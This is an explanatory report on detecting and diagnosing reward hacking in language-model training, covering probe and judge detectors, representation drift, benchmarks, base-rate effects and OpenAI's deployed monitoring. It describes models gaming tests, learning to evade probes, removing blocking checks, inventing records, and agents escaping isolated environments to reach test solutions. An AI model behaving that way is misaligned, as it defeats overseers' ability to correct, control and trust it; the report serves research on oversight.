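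In tests on similar problems, the probe flagged 51% of hacks and 9.6% of other responses, a difference of only 0.41. By the same formula, a hack would earn about 1.97 points and an honest attempt about 1.26, so hacking was worthwhile even before the model began learning to evade the probe.

Easier problems raise s, so the detector doesn't have to be as good. They also reduced hacking when there was no detector. Six of ten unmonitored runs ended in hacking on a set where the model initially solved 49% of the problems, compared with all ten on the standard set, where it initially solved 20%.

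### How detectors got worse during training

Wong and colleagues built artificial detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, to separate accuracy from robustness. One with 70% accuracy has an r − f of 0.4, almost the same as the probe's. The two detectors should therefore have created similar incentives at first, but the artificial one did at least as well as the probe at preventing hacking and preserving performance.

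Random mistakes have no pattern a model could learn to exploit. A real detector tends to make the same mistakes on similar responses, so training can shift the model towards those responses. Wong and colleagues conclude that robustness may matter more than accuracy measured before training.

Four judges performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy once their verdicts were part of the reward. With GLM 5.1 as judge, the trained model solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% with the original judge, Qwen3 235B. Letting a judge reason before giving its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

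In the runs with a probe penalty, the model first learned kinds of hack that the probe had missed from the start. Once hacking was common, the model's activations also changed. As a result, the probe gave hacks lower scores than it would have given the same text using the original model's activations. Wong and colleagues call this difference "representation drift". The model never had direct access to the probe, so the penalty alone was enough to cause the drift.

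The researchers then trained a more specific probe on hacks from three earlier runs on the same task. Used as a penalty, it suppressed hacking both when they repeated those runs and when they trained on the data in a new order. The repeated runs had no drift, but the reordered runs had an average drift of −0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as large as with the original probe, which had failed to prevent hacking. A low hacking rate under a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the probe still works.

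### Using a detector to choose training examples

A developer can also use a detector to filter the training data without adding a penalty. Wang and colleagues tried this with GRIFT, their detector based on gradient fingerprints. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, after 10 steps in maths and 20 in code. They then sampled responses to the training problems, kept those with accepted answers, and used GRIFT to remove suspected hacks. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining responses, a method called rejection fine-tuning.

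The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. In maths and code, an answer counts only if it passes the wrong-hint test, so copying a leaked answer doesn't help.

| Training | Maths | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, stopped early | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, not stopped | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning on a random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
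| Fine-tuning on TRACE's selection | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on GRIFT's selection | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |

GRIFT's selection gave the best result on all three tasks, but some of the improvement comes from fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning on a random selection of accepted answers gained 1.5 points in maths, compared with 6.6 for GRIFT's selection. In maths, GRIFT closed just over a third of the gap to a model trained without the loophole, and in code it closed about a fifth. Its lead over TRACE on the logic test amounts to only about seven of the 230 questions.

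In code, fine-tuning on responses selected by a less effective filter, either TRACE or random choice, left the model worse than it was at the start. Even with GRIFT, about one in eight of the responses selected in maths still depended on the leaked answer, since 88% passed the wrong-hint test.

The researchers also measured accuracy on prompts that contained the leak, as a rough sign of how much the model relied on it. After fine-tuning on GRIFT's selection, this accuracy fell from 49.5% to 32.8% in code but rose from 42.0% to 45.7% in maths. The maths model had become better at solving problems, but it may have been just as likely to copy an answer.

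This is evidence that a detector can improve training, but it isn't a strong test of whether the detector can withstand optimisation. The researchers filtered the responses once and then fine-tuned the model on those that remained, so the model couldn't try many responses and learn which ones got past GRIFT. Repeating the process would add some optimisation pressure, because each round would train the model on the hacks that the detector had missed.

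### Why filtering may put less pressure on a detector

In the training method that Wong and colleagues used, the model writes 16 responses to each problem, and training compares each response's reward with the group's average. Responses with above-average rewards become more likely, and those with below-average rewards become less likely.

If a smaller group consists of four hacks and the detector flags two, a penalty of 3 points leaves the flagged hacks with 0.5 each and the others with 3.5, for an average of 2. Training then makes the flagged hacks less likely and the unflagged ones more likely. All four are hacks, so the model learns only how to avoid being flagged. If the developer instead drops the flagged responses before calculating the average, the remaining two have equal rewards, and the model learns nothing from the group.

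This could explain why drift appeared only after hacking had become common. By then, many groups would have consisted mostly of hacks, and the rewards within each of those groups would have differed mainly because of the probe's verdict.

Filtering doesn't remove the pressure entirely. Suppose a group contains one unflagged hack, one flagged hack and two honest failures. After the flagged hack is dropped, the unflagged one scores 3.5 against an average of 1.5, so training still strongly encourages it. Unlike a penalty, filtering also doesn't push the model away from the hacks it removes.

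Wong and colleagues compared penalising flagged responses with dropping them, which they call screening. When the detector was a probe, screening eliminated representation drift, but the model still learned to hack in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening had no benefit when the detector was a judge.

The researchers also varied the penalty's strength relative to the rest of the reward. Stronger penalties were associated with fewer runs ending in hacking (a correlation of −0.65) but also with more drift. The correlation with drift was weaker, at 0.24 in magnitude, and accounted for about 6% of the variation between runs. In the most extreme setting, with double the usual weight and a penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed, with the model giving only wrong answers.

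### Tests on medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to two other tasks. In one, the model answered medical questions in which the patient sometimes suggested a wrong diagnosis, and agreeing with it earned half the reward of a correct answer. An ordinary probe penalty did not reduce this behaviour. With screening, a lower threshold and easier questions, the rate of hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, while performance fell by only 1.2 points.

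At the lower threshold, the probe caught 75% of hacks in testing but also flagged 48% of clean responses. It would be a very poor alarm, because people would have to check nearly half of the clean responses. A false positive matters less in screening, where the developer loses one training example.

In the other task, the model wrote short biographies and learned to invent facts because the reward gave too much weight to detail. The improved probe method reduced hacking by only 9 points, and screening did slightly worse than a penalty. The probe caught 68% of hacks in testing but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

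A stronger judge with a lower threshold worked much better, reducing hacking by 86.2 points. The penalty stopped the hack but did not restore all the accuracy the model could have learned. On average, the reference text supported only 32% of the claims in the model's biographies, compared with 49% for a model trained without the loophole.

These experiments covered one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about. No method tested completely removed hacking without some loss of performance.

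### Keeping one detector out, or using them all

A developer with several detectors can keep one out of training, as a check that the model has had no direct incentive to evade. OpenAI's advice to apply no training pressure to the chain of thought is a version of this policy. A detector kept out of the reward can still help to remove a hack, because people can use its alarms to find and fix the underlying bug, which doesn't reward the model for hiding. OpenAI's staff patched two exploits this way.

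The argument for using every detector in training is that if one is held out, a hack that only it catches will continue to earn full reward. By the time someone responds to the detection, the model may be using the hack routinely. In the Anthropic experiments described earlier, wider misbehaviour such as sabotage rose at the same point in training as hacking did.

Using two detectors can also make hacking earn less reward on average than honest work when one detector can't. Suppose each catches 70% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, and their errors are independent. With one detector, r − f is 0.6, below the 0.65 needed in the programming task. If either detector can trigger the penalty, together they catch 91% of hacks and flag 19% of honest attempts, which raises r − f to 0.72, above the threshold.

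Real detectors often share weaknesses, though, which reduces this benefit and makes a held-out detector less reliable. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, while the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. All four had the same instructions and read the same kind of output. Wong and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Drori and others suggesting that penalties based only on a model's outputs can make its reasoning less revealing. Leaving the trace out of the reward may therefore not fully protect it.

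No published experiment appears to compare the two policies directly. The results so far favour keeping at least one check out of training and making it as different as possible from the detectors in the reward. If a judge of finished programs supplies the penalty, for example, the held-out check could be a person who runs a sample of the programs against new tests. In the example at the start of this section, where the alarm rate fell to 1%, a random sample of 50 responses would contain about 12 hacks if the model had learned to evade the detector, and probably at most one if it had stopped hacking.

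## How reliable are detectors on realistic cases?

Most of the detectors covered so far were tested on one or two planted loopholes, usually with small models. A working coding agent can hack in many ways and leaves a long record of messages, file edits and commands, called a trajectory. To measure a detector's errors on trajectories, researchers first have to establish which ones contain a hack, and their method affects which hacks they can count.

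### How researchers decide what counts as a hack

Some researchers design tasks in which a fixed rule can identify the hack. *ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), uses programming problems that have no honest solution, like the impossible tasks in Guan and colleagues' study. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) points out that this shows whether a model cheats when it has no honest option, not whether it would cheat on a task it could solve. *EvilGenie* adds that some of these hacks only correct a faulty test, which a user might welcome. *ImpossibleBench* also does not count attempts to cheat that fail the tests.

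In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) plant exploits in text games that a model can also play honestly. They give the model a simulated file system alongside the game. In some single-player games a hidden file contains the solution, and in others the game's source code has a bug. In two-player games, one file reveals the opponent's instructions and another lets the model insert text into what the opponent reads. A program checks every action and flags any use of these exploits, so no person or judge has to interpret the model's behaviour.

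The rule gives consistent labels, but they can be wrong. It counts a model as a hacker for opening the solution file while looking around, even if the model then ignores the file, and it misses cheating that the designers did not foresee. Roth and colleagues used the games to compare models, not detectors, but a researcher could test a judge by comparing its verdicts with the program's flags.

*EvilGenie* tested three commercial coding agents on 154 hard competition problems and used several automatic checks to look for hacks. The researchers made the final decision on what counted as a hack, reviewing 27 flagged or doubtful solutions by hand but only spot-checking the rest. A hack that got past every check would probably have counted as an honest solution, so the study measures false alarms better than missed hacks.

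For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Darshan Deshpande and colleagues at Patronus AI had Claude Opus 4.5 write realistic programming sessions between a user and an agent. Some contained a specified hack from a list of 54 types, and others looked suspicious but were harmless. Three software engineers reviewed the sessions and accepted about 81%. The final set has 517 sessions, 268 with hacks and 249 without, with an average of 26 messages each.

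The engineers rejected a larger share of the sessions whose hack type was a matter of judgement, such as code written to satisfy a complexity limit, so the benchmark probably contains too few of the hacks that people find hard to recognise. All the sessions come from one model that was asked to act out hacks, and they may differ from what a model does when it hacks for reward.

### Judges, held-out tests and file checks

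*EvilGenie* compares three kinds of check on the same problems, starting with held-out tests. Across the three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Of these, seven were hacks, three used a shortcut that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or didn't handle an unusual case.

The researchers confirmed 14 hacks, so the held-out tests caught only half of them. Four of the others passed every test, including the held-out ones, and three failed even the visible tests. Nine of the 14 hacks came from just nine problems whose tests were wrong or accepted only one of several valid answers. An honest solution could fail these tests, so the reward was partly at fault.

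A check for changes to the test files caught one hack, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro edited the testing script to remove its time limit. The check also flagged several cases where Gemini deleted the script after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up. It missed the other 13 hacks because they put expected answers into the program or read them from a file, which doesn't change the test files.

The third check was a language model that read the problem and the finished program. GPT-5, as the judge, wrongly flagged 3 of the 296 non-hacking solutions by two of the agents (1%). It missed 2 of 12 hacks (16.7%), although the paper's other counts imply that there were only 11. Nearly all of these errors were on the problems with faulty or overly strict tests.

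*EvilGenie* compares these figures with METR's results from longer and more complex tasks, where 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs were hacks. METR's detector also missed 16.7% of hacks, but it wrongly flagged 4.6% of clean runs. The matching miss rates are weak evidence that the miss rate is stable, because they come from two missed hacks in one study and three in the other. With three misses in 18, the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 41%.

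### Judging one trajectory or several

Deshpande and colleagues tested six language models as judges on their 517 trajectories. Each judge received trajectories one at a time or in groups of five or ten, and had to identify which contained hacks and what kind. GPT-5.2 had the highest detection rate in both settings, 45% with single trajectories and 63% with groups.

These percentages are not the share of hacks caught, although the paper describes the 63% that way at one point. It defines the detection rate as a macro F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for finding hacks and one for finding benign trajectories:

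Macro F1 = ½ (F1_hack + F1_benign)

On this mix of trajectories, random guessing would score about 50% and flagging nothing about 33%, so GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than chance on single trajectories. Its flags may still have been informative, because this measure heavily penalises a judge that rarely flags anything. A judge with no false positives would score 45% if it caught about 12% of the hacks, and 63% if it caught about 35%. The 35% estimate is rough because the researchers varied the share of benign trajectories in the groups.

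Claude Opus 4.5 was an extreme case. When it judged trajectories one at a time, everything it flagged was a hack, but it missed most of the hacks, even though the same model had written them. Its detection rate rose by 34 percentage points when it judged ten together.

A judge that sees several trajectories can compare a suspicious step with what other agents did. Most of the improvement came from showing the judge five trajectories instead of one, and showing ten added little. Judges also identified the type of hack better as the share of benign trajectories rose from 25% to 90%. Developers could use this method during training, when a model often writes several responses to the same problem, but it would probably become less effective once hacking was common.

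The judges were good at recognising when an agent had changed the tests or written a program to pass particular test cases. They did much worse on hacks that depend on context, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool. They often accepted a hack because the user in the conversation had accepted it, or because the agent was open about what it was doing. They also dismissed some hacks as poor engineering.

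Adding a second model as a judge may not help much. The three best judges agreed on 90.9% of verdicts, close to the 90.1% agreement between repeated runs of a single judge. Each judge made many mistakes, so they must often have made the same ones.

The gap between these results and those in *EvilGenie* probably comes more from the cases than from the judges. Expected answers written into a short program are easy to see, but a hack in a long conversation can look like an ordinary engineering decision. *EvilGenie* notes that judges in *ImpossibleBench* also did substantially worse on problems from real software projects than on competition problems. So a developer can't assume that a judge's error rates on one kind of task will hold on another.

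### What an alarm means when hacking is rare

Even with known error rates, the share of alarms that are right depends on how common hacking is. This is called the base-rate problem. If p is the share of runs that hack, R is the detector's recall and F is its false-positive rate, then:

Precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Hacking rates differ greatly between current models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models' rates. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also places Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high end of the comparison. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%.

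The table shows what a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would do on 10,000 runs at each of these rates.

| Runs that hack | Hacks caught | Hacks missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Unflagged runs that hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 72 | 8 | 496 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 4.1% | 369 | 41 | 480 | 43% | 0.4% |
| 62.8% | 5,652 | 628 | 186 | 97% | 15% |

When hacking is least common, about seven in eight alarms are false, so people would have to read 568 flagged runs to find 72 hacks. When hacking is most common, almost every alarm is correct, but 15% of the runs the detector doesn't flag are hacks.

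METR's results show the same effect with measured error rates. Its detector caught 15 of the 18 hacks, but its 4.6% false-positive rate on 771 clean runs produced about 35 false alarms, so only about 30% of its alarms were correct.

If 0.8% of runs involve hacking and the detector has 90% recall, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.73% for half of its alarms to be right. The existing benchmarks are too small to confirm a rate that low. If a judge raised no false alarms on all 249 of Deshpande and colleagues' benign trajectories, its real false-positive rate could be as high as 1.2%, and then only 38% of its alarms would be right. Confirming a rate below 0.73% would take more than 400 benign trajectories with no false alarms.

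The hacking rate is also uncertain. Neither news account explains how Gray Swan decided which runs were hacks. The 0.8% rate must come from several runs per scenario, because one hack in 25 runs would be 4%. It could be one hack in 125 runs, in which case a second hack would double the rate. The scenarios test for cheating, so rates in ordinary work may be quite different.

One model can hack at very different rates on different tasks. In Roth and colleagues' games, the average hacking rate across 12 models was 17.2%, but it ranged from 3.8% for editing the opponent's prompt to 34.8% for exploiting a bug. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution file, but it used the bug in 28% of its trajectories. When three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. Hacking also generally became more common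 as the games became harder. A detector with fixed error rates would therefore give more reliable alarms on hard tasks than on easy ones, and a developer who used one average hacking rate would misjudge how reliable the alarms are on both.

### Monitoring in use at OpenAI

Requiring a second detector to agree can reduce false alarms. Suppose two detectors each have 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, their errors are independent, and an alarm requires both to flag the run. Recall falls to 81%, but the false-positive rate falls to 0.25%. If 0.8% of runs involve hacking, the share of alarms that are correct rises from 13% to 72%. The improvement would be smaller in practice if both detectors tended to flag the same innocent runs.

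OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a deployed system with several checks of this kind. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) give the details:

1. Probes read a model's activations and flag anything that looks concerning. OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms.
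2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads the available history and can run code to check what happened.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI sends reinforcement learning runs of its most advanced models, and its staff's use of the coding agent Codex, directly to the reviewer without screening them with the probes first. When a training example sets off an alarm, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data, in line with its earlier advice against penalising a model's reasoning.

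OpenAI expanded the system after an incident in July 2026, when agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and reached stored solutions to the test. OpenAI's misconduct monitors were not running during the test.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with the expanded monitoring system switched on. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to stop them.

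OpenAI expanded the system after learning what the agents had done, so the replay shows that the new monitors can detect this incident, but they might not detect a different one as quickly. The replay also can't show how staff would have handled the alarm on the day. The timings come from OpenAI, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation of the replay has appeared.

A live case in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model used DNS queries, which normally look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its most advanced models while it strengthened the barriers.

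Two successful detections are weak evidence of how many incidents the system misses. Even if the two incidents were a random sample of all serious incidents, a system with a recall of only 22% would catch both about 5% of the time. The sample was not random, since OpenAI chose the July incident for the replay, and an incident that the monitors missed in September might have gone unreported. OpenAI has tested the monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but did not publish the detection rates.

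False alarms also affect how quickly people respond. Only alarms from the training of the most advanced models can summon staff at any hour. Alarms from other activity can summon staff only during working hours, except for internal Codex use, where OpenAI has switched off these calls. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested an earlier version of the system and found gaps in its coverage. OpenAI says it has fixed most of them.

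The system monitors for misconduct in general, such as deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. The July incident resembles reward hacking because the agents searched for test solutions. The September case concerns a broken restriction, so detecting it does not show that the monitors would detect a flawed reward. A model that pads its answers because the reward favours length does not break a rule or deceive anyone, so a misconduct monitor is unlikely to flag it.

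### Hacks that nobody has labelled

Measured recall covers only the hacks that someone has identified. If researchers know of 100 hacks and a detector catches 90, its measured recall is 90%. If the same runs contain another 100 hacks that nobody has recognised, and the detector misses them all, its real recall is 45%. More tests on the known hacks would make the 90% figure more precise but wouldn't correct the overestimate.

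OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work for long periods. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to the model. The failures described are unwanted actions in general, so they do not show how many reward hacks the tests missed.

The number of hacks a detector misses can be estimated by checking a random sample of what it has passed. OpenAI sends 5% of the activity that its probes do not flag to the reviewer model. Suppose the probes pass 100,000 conversations, and the reviewer reads 5,000 of them and finds hacks in four. The probes have missed about 80 hacks in total, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 200. If the reviewer recognises only half of the hacks it reads, the best estimate doubles to 160. The estimate also leaves out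 any type of hack that the reviewer never recognises.

A developer could estimate how many hacks two detectors have missed from the overlap between their findings, just as biologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two catches. If one detector finds 40 hacks, the other finds 30, and 20 of these are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The detectors have found 50 different hacks, so about ten remain. The method assumes that the detectors make independent errors. If they had 28 hacks in common, the estimated total would fall to 43 and only about one hack would seem to be missing. But the overlap might be large because both detectors overlook the same hacks, in which case the estimate would be too low. Estimates based on Deshpande and colleagues' judges, which agreed on nine verdicts in ten, would probably be too low for this reason.

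Other methods don't depend on a list of known hacks. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses a reasoning model to find failures from users' responses. A complaint can reveal a problem that no test anticipated, but only if the user notices it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that keep changing a task to draw out misbehaviour. These auditors have found models removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Because the auditors search for conditions that produce a failure, they can show that it is possible but not how often it happens in ordinary work.

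How often misalignment occurs remains unknown. When OpenAI began publishing reports of individual cases in September 2026, it warned that they were not evidence of how common it is, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour*. OpenAI also acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take long observation to detect.

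## How does one get from an alarm to the fault in the reward?

An alarm means a policy or response looks unusual. It does not prove that the reward is misspecified, and even when the reward is at fault, the alarm rarely shows which part is wrong. Engineers who change the reward too soon may damage a sound one and leave the real problem in place.

### Other explanations for an alarm

The fault may be in the simulator. In Riverraid, for example, a simulator bug held the plane still for some of Pan and colleagues' agents. The natural repair is to fix the simulator and leave the reward unchanged. If agents retrained in the repaired game fly normally, the reward was not the main problem.

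A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose a robot earns a point for reaching its charger, which is always beside the door during training. Going to the door earns the same reward as going to the charger, so the robot may learn either goal. If someone then moves the charger and the robot still goes to the door, it earns nothing. The reward is correct, but the training situations did not distinguish between the two goals, so the repair is to vary the charger's position during training.

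An undertrained policy may behave oddly because it has not yet learned the task. Early in training, a policy that controls traffic might stop a car on the ramp because it can't yet merge. Such a mistake should appear from the start and become rarer with training, whereas a learned hack becomes more common. Some cases are less clear. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes wrong programs that language models wrote before reinforcement learning and kept writing afterwards because the tests accepted them.

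Finally, the detector may have raised the alarm because the policy improved. The larger Riverraid networks scored more points than the smaller ones and shot less often. A detector with a small network as its trusted policy could flag the drop in shooting.

A useful first check is whether the flagged behaviour gets a higher proxy reward than the intended one. On the highway ramp it does, because average speed is higher when the car stops. The robot at the door gets a lower reward than it would at the charger, so its reward is not the cause. But a simulator bug or a real improvement can also raise the proxy reward, so someone has to look at what the policy did.

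### Testing a suspected loophole

If the reward still looks like the likely cause, an engineer can look for the fault in four steps:

1. Group the flagged cases by what they have in common, such as the task, the source of the data or the kind of shortcut.
2. Propose a loophole that would explain one group.
3. Change only the part of the reward or environment that contains the suspected loophole.
4. Rescore saved responses with the changed reward or, if the loophole is in the environment, run the model again. Then, if the cost is acceptable, train one model with the change and another without it.

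Rescoring is cheap and shows whether the reward accepted bad work. Only retraining shows whether accepting it changed what the model learned.

### Finding a loophole by clustering

In the TRACE study, Wang and colleagues grouped responses without labels. They used the mixed maths data, in which only some problems had the answer as their problem number. Once the model had learned to hack, they sorted its responses into two clusters by TRACE score alone, which measures how early the model could have earned the reward. They then asked another language model how samples from the two clusters differed, and it correctly identified the problem numbers as the loophole. When they grouped the responses by a text monitor's verdicts instead, the comparison did not reveal the loophole.

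This single success doesn't show how often the method works, and the study's account of it gives no accuracy figure for the clusters. TRACE's F1 score on such mixed data came from a threshold, not from clustering. The language model was also told in its prompt that one kind of case was hacking and that such cases typically had hints at the beginning of the question. An engineer looking for an unknown loophole could not have written that prompt.

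The clusters may differ in several ways at once. Wang and colleagues put the hints only in olympiad problems, so an investigator might have attributed the difference to the style or difficulty of those problems instead of the hints. Replacing the problem number with a wrong one, and changing nothing else, would separate these explanations. The clustering method also always produces two groups, so with an honest model it might only separate easy problems from hard ones.

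### Testing the same answer in an equivalent form

An engineer can sometimes expose a loophole by changing a problem in a way that should not affect a real solution. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this with logic puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a general rule that explains the directions.

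Suppose train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A good rule is that trains with a red car are eastbound. But a model can also answer "train0 is eastbound", which labels both trains correctly without giving a rule. A verifier that checks only the labels accepts both answers.

Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars, keep their colours and other attributes, and score the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the answer that names train0 fails because no train has that name any more. The test also catches lists disguised as rules, such as a rule that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars. Since the model doesn't answer again, random variation between its answers can't affect the result.

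The table shows results for six of the models on the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column is the sum of the other two, which is the score the original verifier would have given.

| Model | Real rules | Shortcuts | Accepted by the original verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
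| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The original verifier would have ranked GPT-5 nano first, although that model found almost no real rules. Across all 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort.

Helff and colleagues found shortcuts only in models trained on verifiable rewards, although they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Such training does not always produce shortcuts. OLMo-3 32B was trained this way and used none, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which received more of the same training, used 13.

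To test whether the verifier could cause the shortcuts, the researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one rewarded by the original verifier and the other by the verifier with renamed objects. With the original verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250 and then separated, with a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renamed version, the gap stayed near zero.

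Only the verifier differed between the runs, so they give much stronger evidence of cause than the comparison between finished models, though they are only one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle. Retraining also takes a lot of computing power. The experiment used 64 high-end graphics processors for about 48 hours.

### When a flawed test changes little

In Helff and colleagues' puzzles, one trick works on every problem, whereas weak unit tests usually have a different gap in each task. Zhang's July 2026 study tested what happens when a model trains on tests with such natural gaps.

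The tasks were short Python problems from a benchmark called MBPP. In one set of runs, a program earned a reward if it passed the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass a separate set of automatically generated tests, about 105 per task. Both sets of runs used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, 250 training tasks, five random seeds and number of steps. Zhang scored all the models with the larger kind of test set on tasks they had not trained on.

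Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model. A task's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the larger test set among those that pass the original tests. If ten programs pass the original tests and four of those fail the larger set, the leakiness is 40%.

Zhang preregistered the main analyses, fixing them in writing before seeing the results. One tested whether training on the original tests lowered performance on new tasks by at least 1.5 percentage points. The measured loss was 0.20 points, with an upper 95% confidence bound of 0.75, so any harm was probably small. But the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points.

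In a second registered analysis, the leakiness scores predicted where the original tests would reward programs that failed the larger set, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On leaky tasks, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. An engineer could therefore use the scores to find most of the tasks with weak tests before training.

The model did not learn to exploit the gaps more over time. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang then trained two other small models for twice as long, and none of the 12 runs showed the growth that the registered test was designed to detect. For one of these models, the test would probably have missed a rise of about four percentage points.

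Other checks suggest the mistakes came from the models' earlier training. In an analysis that was not preregistered, Zhang examined 11 persistent errors. Among programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, untrained models produced nine of them at least as often as trained models did. On leaky tasks, the trained model also did slightly worse than its counterpart on new problems, but one of the other models showed the opposite result.

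The two retraining experiments probably had different results because they involved different kinds of loophole. Listing the eastbound trains is one strategy that earns a reward on every puzzle. In Zhang's largest group of persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no common trick to learn. The models were also small and the tasks short, so larger models on longer tasks might behave differently. Zhang is the only author, and discloses that language models ran the analyses and drafted the paper, while a human made the final decisions.

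### From flagged programs to a missing test

One MBPP task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a piece of text. Suppose a model makes 200 attempts, 100 pass the three original tests, and a detector flags 40 of those 100.

An engineer reads the 40 programs. Ten are correct but oddly written. The other 30 replace the recorded length whenever a new run ends, even if the new run is shorter, so they return the length of the last run instead of the longest. In each of the three tests, the longest run happens to come last, so the incorrect programs still pass.

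The engineer suspects that the tests lack a case where a shorter run follows the longest one. The text "ABCdE" is such a case. The correct answer is 3, but the faulty programs return 1. The corrected reward requires a program to pass this test as well as the original three.

Rescoring the saved attempts with the new test lowers the number accepted from 100 to 66, and the measured pass rate from 50% to 33%, although the programs have not changed. The test rejects the 30 programs known to be faulty and four that the detector missed. The engineer reads those four and finds the same mistake.

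To find out whether the missing test affected learning, the engineer adds similar cases to other tasks that ask for a longest or largest item, then trains two models from the same starting point, one with the old tests and one with the new. If the mistake becomes more common only with the old tests, the gap in the tests introduced or reinforced it. If it stays at its original rate with the old tests and becomes rarer with the new ones, the old reward only failed to correct it. If it stays equally common in both models, the cause is probably something else, such as too little training.

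### Checking the corrected reward

A correction can introduce errors that make the reward worse, as happened on this same task. The larger test set that Zhang used replaced the three original tests with 102 new ones, whose expected answers come from a reference program that contains the mistake in the example. For the text "Aaa", the expected answer is 0 instead of 1. In total, 48 of the new tests have wrong answers, so a correct program fails while a copy of the faulty reference passes every test.

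Zhang found such problems only by checking the programs that had failed the larger set. In the first check, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on the tests and not on the program. In a second, 6 of 20 programs labelled as wrong were mislabelled. Zhang then reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger set and judged 48% of them to be truly wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. Trusting the larger set would therefore have about doubled the count of wrong programs.

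Dropping the old tests also let programs that failed them earn rewards. This accounted for 987 of the 70,431 rewards (1.4%) in the runs that used only the larger set. Requiring programs to pass both sets would have prevented this, but it would still have rejected correct programs wherever the new answers were wrong.

Renaming the trains can also miss a shortcut. A model could describe each eastbound train by a full list of its attributes and join the descriptions with "or". That answer contains no names, so it could pass both of Helff and colleagues' checks without giving a general rule, and the gap between the two scores would stay near zero.

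An engineer can look for some of these faults before retraining. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, or giving it many varied inputs to see what it wrongly accepts. For example, a verifier might treat printed output as proof that a program works. The engineer should also run correct solutions written in different ways through the new verifier to see what it wrongly rejects. After retraining, the engineer needs to check a fresh random sample of accepted responses, because a search for the old mistake would miss any new one.
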